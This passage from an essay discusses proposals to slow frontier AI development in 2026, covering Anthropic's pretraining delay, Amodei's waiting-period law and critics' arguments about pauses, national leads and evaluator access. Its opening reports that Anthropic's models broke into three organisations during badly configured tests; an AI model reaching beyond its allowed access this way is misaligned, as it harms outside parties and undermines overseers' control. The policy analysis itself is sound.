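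In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it paused external hacking evaluations and stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards.

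Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model, the stage when a model learns most of its abilities from a huge body of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 are to follow. The company also began reviewing its training environments and data. If it judges in January that safety and security have not improved enough, it will wait longer.

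No incident prompted this delay, so Anthropic could do the work before the new model existed. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. This shows that the company used the time, but not how secure it is now, because one serious remaining flaw could matter more than thousands of minor ones it has fixed.

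### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a much longer delay than any of these pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if companies used the time to improve alignment. Under his plan, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

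He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. That year's models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can study, so if he is right, a year of research is worth more now than it was then. This reasoning also gives some support to delaying a slowdown until models are close to the dangerous level, although a company that waits too long may pass that level before it stops.

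NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he proposes for the time:

- repairing weaknesses in monitoring, sandboxes and training environments
- research on keeping models aligned as they become more capable
- research on what happens inside models
- better tests and independent audits

A slowdown for these purposes could have checkpoints instead of an end date. When a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would have to provide evidence of specific safety properties before increasing capability further. This meets Neuber and Ott's demand for a way to end the measure, if someone can say what evidence would be enough. If nobody can, the slowdown will either drag on or end when managers lose patience.

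*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for a law, including a waiting period before companies use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. It is meant to keep people involved when AI systems do much of the work of building new ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety research.

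Slowing down also delays AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a delay of a year or two would mean that some people die before a cure arrives. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of a later disaster enough to justify those deaths.

### If only one company slows down

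If only the leading company pauses, the pause can't delay the first dangerous system by more than that company's lead. Suppose the leader would build a dangerous system in 12 months and its closest rival would build one in 15. If the leader pauses for six months, the rival finishes first, and the first dangerous system arrives three months later than it would have, not six. If both companies pause for six months, it arrives six months later.

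Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. By that estimate, a two-year slowdown would outlast the American lead even if every American company joined, unless China slowed down too or the lead grew.

Amodei therefore proposes cooperation among companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, and an attempt to reach agreements with China. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which could lengthen the lead. He rejects stopping altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI commentator thezvi replies that the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that there are other ways to restrain China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,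 he asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so it will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused any deal, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Because the pause would serve diplomacy as well as research, it might be worthwhile even if researchers learned little during it. But the plan's success depends on how China responds, and pausing before any agreement would use up part of the lead.

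In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also wants companies to stop. He compares them to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down. He considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He optimistically assumes that it would take six more generations of models to reach extreme capabilities, and six such waits add up to only 84 days.

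As his comparison suggests, driving slower doesn't help a driver who can't see the edge and won't stop before it. The comparison is less apt if driving slower improves the view. Amodei expects a slowdown to do this by giving researchers longer to study each model. The disagreement is mainly about how much companies would learn during a slowdown, and whether they would stop if they saw danger. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of why Anthropic would recognise this in time.

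### If progress catches up afterwards

A pause in one kind of work may delay the danger only slightly, because other work continues. Anthropic's researchers run smaller experiments while pretraining is paused, and can use what they learn in the next model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects this work to offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

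Lifland's model suggests that nearly all of the six-week delay is offset, so dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The two views may be compatible, because Anthropic's next model could arrive weeks late while later, dangerous models are only days late.

A waiting period would do more, because it applies to every new model that a company wants to use for research. Lifland gives these median estimates, all very uncertain:

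| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law limited to models with significantly greater capabilities would probably have less effect. Even the higher estimate is well short of Amodei's extra year or two.

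Lifland would prefer a longer wait, together with a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei would rather block models that reach a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. A cap slows the research that would otherwise make up for the time lost in a pause, and inspectors can enforce it without judging whether a model is safe. But it also applies to companies that have made their models safe, so it gives companies less reason to make them safe than Amodei's rule would.

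Long pauses carry a further risk, similar to that of suddenly ending the spraying. If companies stopped training models for two years but kept buying chips and designing better methods, the first model afterwards might be far more capable than any before it, and staff would have had no chance to learn from the models in between. A limit that rises gradually would avoid such a jump, just as phasing out the particles would avoid a sudden rise in temperature.

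Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI company Argil, has a different objection. He argues that Amodei's plan gives regulators great power without saying who would control them, and that large companies could use the rules to shut out competitors. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, and would require a clear administrative procedure before an agency could block a model. These limits address part of the objection, but they don't ensure that the agency is competent or independent.

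### If nobody uses the time well

The pauses of 2026 show that companies can use a short delay for repairs. Alignment research is harder to schedule. Engineers can list the services that connect a sandbox to the internet and check each one, but nobody has a similar list of what researchers must learn before they can trust a system far more capable than people. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing this with high confidence, even if they use AI to speed up the work.

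An extra year could help if research made some progress in that time. Suppose a year's work cut the chance of a permanent catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The world would gain, on average, one hundredth of the value of its future after that point, which could be worth far more than the year. If the research achieved nothing, the world would gain only the year, minus whatever good AI would have done in it.

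Companies also have to decide when they have used the time well enough to continue. Anthropic will judge its own progress in January, as OpenAI did before it resumed training in October. Both companies had agreed to give embedded independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would let outsiders check such decisions. According to thezvi, the evaluators have not received that much access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see how a company tested its repairs has to rely on the company's word that it is ready.
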